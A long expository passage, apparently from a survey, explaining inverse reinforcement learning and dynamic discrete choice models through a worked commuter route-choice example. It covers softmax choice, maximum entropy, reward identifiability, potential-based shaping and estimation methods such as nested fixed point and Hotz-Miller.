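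The ratio of the weights is more meaningful than the separate weights. Pitombeira-Neto, Santos and colleagues (2021), in *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying all the weights and the scale of the shocks by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so even unlimited data would reveal only the weights relative to that scale. If the estimated weights for drivers in one city are half as large as those for drivers in another, both groups have the same value of time. The drivers with the smaller weights may care half as much about both time and money, or their choices may depend twice as much on things the analyst can't see.

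Tran and colleagues add that the ratio is a value of time only if the toll and the time saved are unrelated to the unobserved influences. Suppose the operator charges $4 at rush hour, when more drivers are late for work, and $2 at other times. Some drivers would pay the higher toll because they are late. The analyst would underestimate how much drivers dislike paying, and so overestimate the value of time.

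### Choices that lead to further choices

A driver who takes the bridge still has to choose a street at the junction. To value the bridge, the analyst needs to know the value the driver expects from that choice before learning the shocks there.

The calculation above already contains the answer. The chance that every action's total is below $u$ is $\exp(-e^{-u/\sigma}\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma})$, which is a Gumbel distribution again, moved up by $\sigma\log\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\sigma}$. If the shocks average zero, this amount is the expected value of the best action. Using it in place of the maximum in the Bellman equation gives the soft Bellman equation:

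$$V(s)=\sigma\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\sigma},\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The probability of an action is then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\sigma}$$

John Rust used this model for the bus engines in Madison. It relies on two assumptions, which *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) calls additive separability and conditional independence. The first is that the shock is added to the reward. The second is that, once the next state is known, the shocks there do not depend on earlier ones. A driver who is in a hurry for the whole trip violates the second assumption, because the hurry affects the choices both at home and at the junction.

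The soft value of a state is always higher than the value of its best action when there is more than one action, because each extra action is another chance of a favourable shock. Take the commuter network, where all three routes last 20 minutes, and let each minute count as −0.1, with $\sigma=1$ and no discounting. The driver in this example has no feelings about the bridge itself. Each street from the junction is worth −0.8, so the junction is worth

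$$\log(e^{-0.8}+e^{-0.8})=-0.8+\log 2=-0.11$$

The bridge itself has a reward of −1.2, so choosing it is worth −1.31 in total, compared with −2.0 for the highway. The difference is log 2, so the driver is twice as likely to take the bridge, choosing it with probability two thirds and the highway with probability one third. The driver then divides the bridge trips equally between the streets. Each of the three routes therefore has a probability of one third, as expected for equally good routes.

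### Routes that share a road

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced softmax choice to IRL in 2007 with a method called Bayesian IRL. The analyst assigns each reward function a prior probability before seeing any data, then combines these priors with the likelihood of the observed actions. This gives a probability for every reward function instead of a single best guess, so the analyst can see how much uncertainty remains. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that these probabilities are difficult to compute except in small environments.

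Ramachandran and Amir applied the softmax rule to values from the ordinary Bellman equation, not the soft one. The driver's present choice is noisy, but the value of each option is calculated as if all later choices will be perfect. In the commuter network, the best route through the bridge is worth −2.0, the same as the highway. The highway therefore has a probability of one half and each street route one quarter, although all three routes are equally good.

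Ziebart and colleagues used a similar network to criticise this result. Routes compete only at each junction, so routes that share a first road have to divide that road's probability between them. Researchers call this label bias, and it makes the probabilities depend on the direction of travel. On the drive home, the commuter chooses between the highway, North Street and South Street straight away, so each has a probability of one third. The most probable route may also not be the best. If the highway took 22 minutes, it would still have a probability of 45 per cent on the drive to work, compared with 27.5 per cent for each of the quicker street routes.

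Label bias also distorts the inferred rewards. If drivers use the three routes equally, an analyst using this method would have to explain why two thirds of them take the bridge, and would conclude that they value crossing it as much as saving seven minutes. On the Pittsburgh taxi trips, the model that gives equally good routes equal probabilities predicted drivers' routes slightly better.

Giving equal probability to every route with the same reward can cause the opposite problem. Suppose that North Street and South Street are two sides of the same small square. A driver might see only two options, the highway and the bridge, and use each half the time. Under the soft Bellman equation, there are three routes, so the highway has a probability of one third. If the map showed nine parallel streets after the bridge, that probability would fall to one tenth. The model should not predict more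 drivers on the bridge just because a mapmaker split a street in two.

How the model treats overlapping routes affects its explanations as well as its predictions. For the commuter who crosses the bridge on three mornings in ten, if the two streets count as a single option, the inferred dislike of the bridge is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, or 8.5 minutes at 0.1 per minute. If they count as separate options, each street route has a probability of 0.15 against 0.7 for the highway, and the inferred dislike is log(0.7/0.15) = 1.54, or more than 15 minutes.

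The right answer depends on how much the unobserved influences differ between the streets. If an errand or an accident can make one street much more attractive than the other, having both is useful, and independent shocks describe the situation well. If the same things affect both streets, the second street adds almost nothing. Tran and colleagues describe nested recursive logit, which allows for this with a different $\sigma$ at each junction. In the commuter network, keeping $\sigma$ at 1 at home and setting it to 0.5 at the junction gives the highway a probability of 41 per cent. As $\sigma$ at the junction approaches zero, the highway's probability approaches one half. The probabilities from Bayesian IRL are therefore reasonable here if the two streets are close substitutes, but the method produces the same probabilities even if they are not.

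### The same policy from maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues reached softmax choice in 2008 without assuming anything about shocks. To choose between patterns of behaviour with the same feature totals, they used a principle that the physicist Edwin Jaynes had proposed in 1957. Of all the distributions that fit what is known, it recommends the one with the highest entropy,

$$H(P)=-\sum_{\zeta}P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$$

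where $\zeta$ stands for a route. Entropy is zero when one route is certain and largest when all routes are equally likely. The commuter's average of 0.3 bridge crossings per trip fixes the highway's probability at 0.7 but leaves open how the other 0.3 is divided. Entropy is highest when each street route has 0.15. Any other division would claim a preference between the streets that the feature totals do not support. If the commuter in fact always takes North Street, the model will be wrong about this until the analyst adds a feature that distinguishes the streets.

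To find the distribution in general, let $f_\zeta$ be the feature totals of route $\zeta$ and $\mu_E$ the observed average. The standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints attaches a multiplier to each constraint, which acts as a price for violating it. With a list of multipliers $w$ for the features and one more, $\lambda$, to make the probabilities add up to 1, the condition for a maximum is

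$$-\log P(\zeta)-1+w\cdot f_\zeta+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}$ over all routes. The multipliers have turned into reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability by about 2.7.

A distribution over whole trajectories works well on a road map, where an action always leads to the same place. When outcomes are uncertain, it mixes the driver's choices with luck. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for this case that assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Gleave and Toyer show that this approximation can make the model risk-seeking.

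Suppose, for example, that a driver can take a road that always lasts 20 minutes or a shortcut that lasts 10 or 30 minutes with equal probability. The average is the same, so at 0.1 per minute both options should be worth −2.0. The approximation instead gives the shortcut a value of

$$\log(0.5e^{-1}+0.5e^{-3})=-1.57$$

and predicts that 61 per cent of drivers will take it. It also implies that 88 per cent of those drivers will have the quick trip, as if they could partly choose the traffic. An analyst who saw drivers split evenly between the two roads would wrongly infer that they dislike the shortcut.

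Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, solved this problem in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the choices. The causal entropy of a policy is

$$H_c(\pi)=E_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

"Causal" means that each choice may depend on what has already happened but not on what happens later, as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains. A driver deciding whether to take the shortcut does not yet know how long it will take.

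Gleave and Toyer give a full derivation of the resulting policy. Attaching multipliers $w$ to the feature totals turns the problem into maximising

$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary sequential decision problem with a bonus for being unpredictable, and we again solve it backwards from the end of the trip. In each state, the best policy maximises $\sum_a\pi(a)[Q(a)-\log\pi(a)]$, where $Q(a)$ includes the value of what comes later. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must make no difference, so $Q(a)-\log\pi(a)$ is the same for every action. Therefore $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$, which is the softmax rule with $\sigma=1$. Substituting this policy into the sum gives the state a value of $\log\sum_a e^{Q(a)}$, which is the soft Bellman equation.

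### Finding the weights

The remaining task is to find the multipliers that make the feature totals match. On a road map, the log-likelihood of one observed route is $w\cdot f_\zeta-\log Z$. When a weight changes slightly, the first term changes by the route's own feature total and the second by the average total that the model predicts. Averaged over the record, the gradient, which is the direction of steepest improvement, is therefore

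$$\nabla_w=\mu_E-\mu(\pi_w)$$

or observed features minus expected features. It is zero exactly when the totals match, so the weights that satisfy the entropy constraints are also those that make the record most probable. Gleave and Toyer extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided there are enough demonstrations for the observed outcomes to reflect their true probabilities.

The algorithm starts with any weights for which $Z$ is finite and repeats three steps:

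1. In the backward pass, it works back from the destination with the soft Bellman equation to compute the value of each state and the probability of each action.
2. In the forward pass, it starts all trips at their origins and moves them through the network in proportion to these probabilities, adding up the features they are expected to collect.
3. In the update, it raises the weight of each feature that people collected more of than the model expects, and lowers the weight of each feature that they collected less of.

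If the weight on bridge crossings starts at zero, the commuter's expected number of crossings per trip is 0.67, but the observed average is 0.3. The gradient is −0.37, so with a step size of 1 the weight becomes −0.37. The expected number of crossings falls to 0.58, and the next update lowers the weight to −0.65. The updates become smaller and the weight settles at −1.54, where the expected number of crossings is 0.3. The weight on minutes never changes, because every route takes 20 minutes and the observed and expected totals are always equal.

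The two passes avoid listing every route. On a road map, the log-likelihood also has no false peaks where the search could get stuck. The likelihood in Bayesian IRL can have such peaks, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*.

### When the models coincide

Economists who assume Gumbel shocks and computer scientists who maximise causal entropy thus arrive at the same equations. Mai and Jaillet (2020), in *A Relation Analysis of Markov Decision Process Frameworks*, prove that a decision problem with an entropy bonus and one with independent Gumbel shocks have the same values and policy, apart from a constant in how the rewards are measured. The equivalence holds for inferring rewards as well as predicting behaviour. The weight on the entropy bonus corresponds to $\sigma$.

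Recursive logit is the version of this model for road networks, in which a traveller chooses one road after another until reaching the destination. It coincides with dynamic discrete choice and maximum entropy IRL if all three use the same states, actions and features, and if:

- the shocks are independent Gumbel shocks with the same scale everywhere
- each action leads to a known place
- later rewards count as much as earlier ones
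- every trip eventually ends at the destination.

The probability of each route is then proportional to $e^{R/\sigma}$, where $R$ is the route's total reward. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues obtain this formula by multiplying the choice probabilities along a route. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.

The last condition can fail even when every road has a negative reward. Suppose a junction has two loops that lead back to it, each taking 5 minutes at a reward of −0.1 per minute. Each extra circuit multiplies a route's weight by $e^{-0.5}$ but doubles the number of possible routes, so the total weight of routes with a given number of circuits grows by a factor of $2e^{-0.5}=1.21$ per circuit. The sum over all routes is therefore infinite, and the probabilities are undefined. With 8-minute loops, the factor is 0.90 and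 the sum is finite.

If outcomes are uncertain, dynamic discrete choice still agrees with maximum causal entropy IRL, but not with the 2008 approximation. With discounting, the soft Bellman equation still holds, but the simple formula for whole routes does not. Nested recursive logit also differs from standard maximum entropy IRL, because it uses different scales at different junctions.

### What the randomness stands for

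Two analysts can obtain the same weights from these equations and still disagree about why people's choices vary. Tran and colleagues warn that different interpretations of the entropy term imply different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

If the randomness comes from unobserved tastes and circumstances, people always choose what is best for them, and having more options makes them better off. Pitombeira-Neto and colleagues take this view, arguing that drivers do not choose roads by chance. If South Street closes in the example where each route has a probability of one third, the expected value of the trip falls from −0.90 to −1.31, a loss equivalent to four minutes of driving. The value falls because South Street would have suited the driver best on some days.

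If the randomness is error, the same closure doesn't make the driver worse off, since the remaining routes also take 20 minutes. Under both interpretations, half of the drivers will now use the highway and half the bridge, so traffic counts can't be used to tell which is right. A planner deciding whether to pay for keeping the street open would need to know. Experience or a navigation app could also make choices more consistent if the randomness is error.

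Information costs are another possible source of randomness. Rawat and Rust cite work by Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who showed in 2015 that softmax choices can result when information about the options is costly and people decide how much of it to acquire. In the toll example, if a new sign halved the cost of learning how much time the toll road saves, the scale $\sigma$ would halve too. The share of drivers taking the toll road would rise from 60 to 69 per cent at a $2 toll and fall from 45 to 40 per cent at a $4 toll. If the drivers already knew the times and were responding to private circumstances, the sign would change nothing. Matějka and McKay's result covers a single decision. According to Rawat and Rust, extending it to a series of decisions would require a model of how people's beliefs change as they learn.

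Computer scientists often treat the randomness as a modelling device. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* traces the entropy bonus to a practical technique from 1991 that kept learning programs from settling on one action too early. Gleave and Toyer mention a more formal justification, that the maximum entropy distribution gives the best guaranteed predictions if an adversary can choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data. Neither argument requires people to value unpredictability, and Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why they would. An analyst who takes this view can use the model to predict behaviour under present conditions, but has no theory of how $\sigma$ would change with a new sign, a navigation app or a closed street.

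## Why the same behaviour fits many reward functions

Two analysts can agree about where the randomness in people's choices comes from, have unlimited data, and still infer different reward functions. Identification is the economists' term for whether unlimited data would single out one function. For sequential choices, such as a driver's turns along a route, it usually would not, even if the analyst knows the road network, the driver's exact choice probabilities and what the driver believes about the roads. Mistaken beliefs add to the problem.

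### Four rewards and two probabilities

Under the softmax rule, the odds of two actions depend only on the difference between their values. In the commuter network with three 20-minute routes, a value of −0.1 per minute and $\sigma$ = 1, the driver crosses the bridge on two mornings in three. The bridge must therefore be worth log 2 = 0.69 more than the highway, counting whatever follows each choice. The same choices would fit values of −1.31 and −2, or 8.69 and 8. At the junction, the driver's even split shows only that the two streets have equal value.

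The analyst wants to infer four rewards, for the highway, the bridge and the two streets. The policy provides only two numbers, the share of drivers who take the bridge and the share of those who then choose North Street, so two unknowns remain. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that, in general, $n$ states with $k$ actions each have $nk$ rewards but only $n(k-1)$ free probabilities, which leaves one unknown per state. In a city with 10,000 junctions and three exits from each, the analyst would have to infer 30,000 rewards from 20,000 probabilities. Recording more trips makes the probabilities more precise but adds no equations.

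The missing numbers are the values of the states. Rearranging the softmax rule gives

$$r(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that an analyst can choose any values for $V$ and obtain a reward function that reproduces the policy exactly. A choice reflects both an action's immediate reward and what the action leads to, and the policy does not show how much each contributes.

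### A reward that only restates the choices

The simplest option is to set $V$ to zero everywhere. With $\sigma=1$, the reward for each action is then the logarithm of its probability, which is −1.10 for the highway, −0.41 for the bridge and −0.69 for each street. The rewards along every route add up to −1.10, and the soft Bellman equation returns the probabilities the analyst started with.

This reward function fits the observed behaviour perfectly but explains none of it, because it is just the table of action frequencies on a different scale. It therefore predicts choices on a new road no better than the table does.

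Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that using the log of each choice's probability as its reward still gives the correct difference in total reward between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The commuter takes the highway on seven mornings in ten and crosses the bridge on the other three, using the two streets beyond it equally often. The total reward for always taking the highway is therefore log 0.7 − log 0.3 − log 0.5 = 1.54 higher than for always crossing the bridge. Maximum entropy IRL gave the same figure for the commuter's dislike of the bridge, but the difference would be the same if the commuter liked the bridge well enough and disliked both streets beyond it.

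### Moving reward along a route

Suppose that two reward functions, $r$ and $r'$, fit the same policy. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the amount by which the value of state $s$ under $r$ exceeds its value under $r'$. Subtracting one version of the equation above from the other gives

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is called potential-based shaping, and $\Phi$ is the potential. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, where they asked which bonuses a programmer can add to a reward function without changing the best policy. Bonuses of this form never change it, but a programmer would need to know more about the environment to rule out a change from any other kind.

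Van der Laan and colleagues state that, for softmax choices with a known $\sigma$ and discount factor, every reward function that fits the policy is a shaped version of the true one. If people always chose the best action, even more reward functions would fit, because the analyst could not tell how much better that action was than the others.

If the junction in the commuter network has a potential of 1 and every other place has a potential of 0, the reward for the bridge rises by 1 because the bridge leads to the junction. The reward for each of the two streets falls by 1 because both streets leave the junction.

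| Road | True reward | Logarithm of the policy | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | −2.0 | −1.10 | −2.0 |
| Bridge | −1.2 | −0.41 | −0.2 |
| Each street | −0.8 | −0.69 | −1.8 |

Under the shaped reward, the junction is worth −1.8 + log 2 = −1.11. Choosing the bridge is worth −0.2 − 1.11 = −1.31, as before, and two thirds of drivers still take it. But an analyst who reads the shaped reward as the drivers' preferences will think that they hardly mind a 12-minute bridge and strongly dislike an 8-minute street.

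Now suppose roadworks send the bridge traffic to a different junction, which has a potential of 0 and a single 8-minute street to work. Under the true reward, the bridge route is worth −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0, the same as the highway, so drivers split evenly. Under the shaped reward, it is worth −0.2 − 0.8 = −1.0, so the analyst predicts that 73 per cent of drivers will take the bridge.

The error arises because the shaped function adds 1 to drivers' reward for crossing the bridge and subtracts it when they leave the junction. After the roadworks, drivers still get the added 1 but never reach the streets where it would be subtracted. Closing South Street would not have caused this error, because bridge drivers would still arrive at the old junction and have the 1 subtracted on North Street, giving −0.2 − 1.8 = −2.0 and the correct even split.

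The advance would also correctly disappear if it were a bonus for arriving at the old junction instead of for crossing the bridge. Rawat and Rust note that the 1999 definition attaches the bonus to the move from one state to the next. An analyst normally estimates a reward for a state and an action, which already has the old destinations averaged into it. The analyst could not tell the two kinds of bonus apart from records in which the bridge always led to the same junction.

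### Scale and foresight

The scale of the rewards is also ambiguous, because choices determine it only relative to $\sigma$. This ambiguity does not affect predictions unless something changes how consistently people choose.

The discount factor can matter more. Two thirds of drivers would also cross the bridge if they ignored everything beyond the next road and each minute lowered their reward by 0.087, because the bridge is 8 minutes shorter than the highway and 8 × 0.087 ≈ 0.69. At the junction they would split evenly, like drivers who plan the whole trip. If both streets then became 10 minutes slower, the share of far-sighted drivers crossing the bridge would fall to 42 per cent, while two thirds of the short-sighted drivers would still cross it. Economists often assume a discount factor because different ones can fit the same choices, although Rawat and Rust cite work by Jaap Abbring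 and Øystein Daljord showing that restrictions on the rewards can make it possible to infer it.

### Fixing some rewards in advance

The most common remedy in economics is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is already known, which supplies the one missing number per state. Rawat and Rust call that action an anchor action and trace the approach to Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller in 1993 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002.

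Suppose the analyst knows that the highway is worth −2.0 and North Street −0.8. Half the drivers at the junction choose North Street, so the junction must be worth −0.8 − log 0.5 = −0.11. One third of the drivers at home choose the highway, so home must be worth −2.0 − log(1/3) = −0.90. Putting these values into the equation for $r$ gives −1.2 for the bridge and −0.8 for South Street, which are the true rewards.

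In practice, researchers often set the anchor to zero because they have no better value. If the analyst in this example does so for North Street, the fit is still perfect, but the estimated reward for the bridge is −2.0, as if crossing it accounted for the whole 20 minutes. The predicted share of drivers using the bridge after the roadworks is then 31 per cent instead of 50. Zero is easier to defend when the anchor action ends the decision process. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serial fiction, in which the anchor is to stop reading.

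Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show how a poor anchor can distort a model of firms entering and leaving a market. Analysts seldom have data on scrap value, the money a firm recovers when it leaves, so they may set it to zero. This makes entry look less attractive than it is, so the estimated entry costs must be low or even negative to explain why firms enter at all. If the analyst then uses the model to predict the effect of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage, the predicted effect can have the wrong sign. Kalouptsidi had earlier found that scrap values in the shipping industry, where data on demolition prices exist, vary widely with market conditions.

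The anchor can also be the average reward across several actions. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy, provided the assumed average is correct. An analyst might get this average from a smaller dataset where rewards were recorded.

Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward function. If the reward depends only on a weight on minutes, it cannot produce the shaped rewards in the table, because no single weight gives a 12-minute bridge a reward of −0.2 and an 8-minute street a reward of −1.8. But if the analyst adds one feature for crossing a bridge and another for using a city street, weights of +1 and −1 on them reproduce the shaped rewards exactly, and the ambiguity returns. A parametric reward therefore solves the problem only if no weighting of its features can reproduce the effect of a potential.

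In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a way to check whether behaviour determines a single reward function, and apply it to a model of a firm deciding how much to invest. With 400 states and no restriction on the reward, they could not recover it even from firms in two environments. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, they recovered all three weights exactly. However, they had generated the behaviour from a reward of that form. With real firms or commuters, choosing the wrong features can produce a unique but incorrect reward function.

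### Observing more than one environment

The roadworks that exposed the shaped reward could also have ruled it out. Both functions give the new street a reward of −0.8, so an even split fits only the true one. Cao and colleagues make this argument general. If people with the same rewards act in two environments, both policies must lead back to the same reward function, so that

$$\sigma\log\pi_1(a\mid s)+V_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s')=\sigma\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+V_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s')$$

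for every state and action. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is $nk$ equations for $2n$ unknown values. If the two environments differ enough, the equations settle everything except a constant added to every reward, which has no effect on choices in the endless, discounted problems that the theorem covers.

Rolland and colleagues define "differ enough" with a test that a computer can run before anyone estimates a reward. The test is to write the equations as a matrix and check that its rank, the number of independent equations, is $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states. All 100 of their randomly generated pairs of 18-state environments passed, with a rank of 35. So did two versions of a 100-square grid that differed in how often moves went astray.

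No matter how many environments there are, the test fails if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. Rain falls whichever road the commuter takes, so an analyst can learn how rain affects the choice between the bridge and the highway, but not how much the commuter dislikes rain itself.

Predictions can still be correct despite that gap. In another grid, Rolland and colleagues added a wind that pushed the agent off course. They could never recover the reward, but after observing agents under four different wind patterns, they could predict the best policy under any other. They give an exact condition for this, which is essentially that data from the new environment would not narrow down the reward any further. In that case, every reward function that fits the old data gives the right policy in the new environment.

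An analyst who can design the environments needs few of them. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), present an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Transport researchers have to rely on the roadworks and closures that happen to occur, and to assume that people's preferences stayed the same throughout. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments differ only slightly, small errors in the estimated probabilities can become large errors in the rewards.

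Comparing people who look different distances ahead gives the same kind of information without any change to the roads. A driver who considers only the next road compares the bridge's own reward with the highway's, and would cross the bridge 69 per cent of the time under the true reward and 86 per cent under the shaped one. A far-sighted driver would cross it 67 per cent of the time under both. Under the true reward, the far-sighted driver's log-odds minus the short-sighted driver's, 0.69 − 0.80 = −0.11, is the value of the junction. Estimating it with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 900 trips by each driver.

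The analyst must also know how far ahead each driver looks and assume that both have the same rewards. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that observing experts with different horizons can reveal the discount factors as well as the rewards. Observing a single person with a deadline may be enough. Cao and colleagues prove that the way that person's choices change as time runs out determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the reward stays the same over time, the analyst knows what each final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

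### Predictions that survive

An analyst who can't use any of these remedies can still make some predictions safely. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues identify these by checking whether every reward function that fits the data gives the same prediction. The table applies this check to the commuter network.

| Change | Drivers on the bridge, true reward | Drivers on the bridge, shaped reward |
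|---|---|---|
| South Street closes | 50% | 50% |
| The bridge's reward falls by 0.5 | 55% | 55% |
| The bridge's cost is halved | 78% | 69% |
| The bridge leads to the new junction | 50% | 73% |
| Drivers ignore everything after the next road | 69% | 86% |

Removing an action is safe, but if this also removes states, the analyst has to check the transitions between those that remain. Adding a fixed amount to a reward is also safe, because the amount is the same whatever the potential. A toll counts as a fixed amount only if the analyst already knows how much a dollar matters in units of reward. A percentage change is not safe in general. For example, halving the bridge's penalty changes the reward by 0.6 under the true reward function and by 0.1 under the shaped one. Changing the transitions or giving one group of people the preferences of another is also usually unsafe.

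Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested this on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model by Paul Scott had assumed that some of the costs of switching land between uses were zero. The researchers added land resale prices, which they treated as a direct measure of the value function and so of the numbers that cannot be inferred from choices. The resale prices contradicted the assumption of zero costs. The models with and without resale prices still predicted the same long-run response of planting to crop returns, which does not depend on those numbers. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to an increase in replanting costs, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

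Predicting behaviour correctly is also not enough to calculate how much better or worse off people will be, which is often what a planner most wants to know.

### Reporting every reward that fits

The analyst can report the range of answers that all the acceptable reward functions give, instead of choosing one function. For the roadworks, suppose the analyst keeps the highway at −2.0 and the new street at −0.8, and assumes only that nobody gains from driving along a road. The bridge and the old streets must then have rewards of zero or less, so the potential of the old junction lies between −0.8 and 1.2. The share of drivers on the bridge after the roadworks is then between 31 and 77 per cent. If the analyst also assumes that 12 minutes on the bridge are at least as bad as 8 minutes on a street, the upper limit falls to 55 per cent.

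Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, developed this approach for problems with many states. A computer finds the lowest and highest values of the analyst's prediction across the reward functions that fit the data and meet the analyst's assumptions. They used it to re-examine a 2007 study of export subsidies by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which had concluded that subsidising export revenue gave the best return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the worst. The ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original study's, but it depended on scrap values being the same in all conditions. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could be best. This result is more useful to a planner than a single estimate because it shows which assumption to investigate.

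Computer scientists use the term "feasible reward set" for all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour. Most work on such sets assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's total reward falls short of the best possible total. The analyst keeps the reward functions under which no demonstrator's shortfall exceeds its limit.

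For example, suppose that drivers can take a highway, a bridge or a tunnel, and that the three rewards are zero or more and add up to 1. One driver splits her trips equally between the highway and the bridge, and another splits his equally between the highway and the tunnel. The analyst accepts that each may lose an average of up to 0.5 per trip compared with always taking the best route. The bridge cannot have the whole reward, because the driver who never uses it would lose 1 per trip. The tunnel is ruled out for the same reason. The highway could have the whole reward even though neither driver always takes it, because each would lose an average of 0.5 per trip.

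Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour. Kim and colleagues prove that with enough varied demonstrators, this set can shrink to only those reward functions under which the truly optimal policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that policy. They also construct cases where maximum entropy IRL, with a separate noise level for each demonstrator, keeps a large error while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Fitting by likelihood tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including their common mistakes.

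The remaining set can still contain uninformative rewards. In the example, a reward of one third for each road passes every test, so the analyst needs another rule to choose a single function. The limits also have to come from outside the data, and a limit that is too low can exclude the true reward.

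## Estimating rewards in large environments

An anchor action or a small set of features may identify a unique reward function, but the analyst still has to find it. The usual search solves the whole decision problem again for each set of weights it tries.

The computation needed for each solution depends on the number of states. One way to solve the soft Bellman equation is to guess the values and apply the equation repeatedly until they settle. Rawat and Rust explain that the work per pass grows with the square of the number of states, and that the values settle slowly when people care about the distant future. With the monthly discount factor of 0.9999 that John Rust used for bus engines, reducing the error tenfold can take 23,000 passes. Policy iteration, which alternates between computing the exact value of a policy and improving it, usually takes only a few rounds, but the work per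 round grows with the cube of the number of states.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. If every variable has 20 possible values, two variables give 400 states and ten give about 10 trillion. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. In route choice, the analyst also has to solve a separate problem for each destination, as Tran and colleagues note. Testing 100 sets of weights with 1,000 destinations therefore means solving 100,000 problems.

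### Nested fixed point estimation

Rust's method for the bus engines, nested fixed point estimation, carries out this search directly. The analyst supplies the recorded states and actions, a discount factor and a reward formula with a few unknown weights, and usually estimates the transition probabilities from the same records. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation using the current weights. The solution is the "fixed point", a value function that the equation leaves unchanged. An outer loop then computes the likelihood of the recorded choices and adjusts the weights to increase it.

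The method makes good use of limited data if the reward formula is right, the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution and people's beliefs match the transition probabilities. It becomes impractical when there are too many states to list. Rawat and Rust report that in 2026 Oğuz and Bray found a way to avoid the inner loop, which made estimation up to a thousand times faster.

### Letting recorded choices stand in for the solution

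Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that the analyst can often avoid solving the decision problem repeatedly, because the data already show what people do next. Their two-step method first estimates the transition probabilities and how often people choose each action in each state. For each action, it then adds up the features people can expect to collect afterwards if they keep behaving as recorded. It also adds the average benefit of the unobserved shocks, which is $-\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for each later choice. Finding the reward weights is then no harder than fitting a model of single choices.

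Take the commuter who uses the highway on seven mornings in ten and divides the bridge trips equally between two streets. All routes last 20 minutes, so only the bridge crossing differs. With $\sigma=1$, the later choice of street adds $-\log 0.5=0.69$ to the value of the bridge. The highway's advantage has to be log(7/3) = 0.85, so the weight $w$ on a crossing must satisfy

$$-(w+0.69)=0.85$$

This gives −1.54, the weight that maximum entropy IRL reached only after many updates.

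The shortcut depends on accurate frequencies. In a record of only ten mornings, the commuter crosses the bridge three times. If the two streets are equally attractive, there is a one in four chance that the commuter takes the same street all three times. The estimated benefit of having a choice is then zero, and the inferred dislike of the bridge is 0.85 instead of 1.54.

Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira addressed this in 2002 by repeating the second step. The estimated weights imply new choice probabilities, which replace the recorded frequencies in the next round. In the example, the two streets have identical features, so the model gives each a probability of one half. The second round therefore adds the correct 0.69 and arrives at −1.54. According to Rawat and Rust, if the rounds converge, they give the same estimate as nested fixed point estimation from the same choices, but require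 solving the decision problem fewer times.

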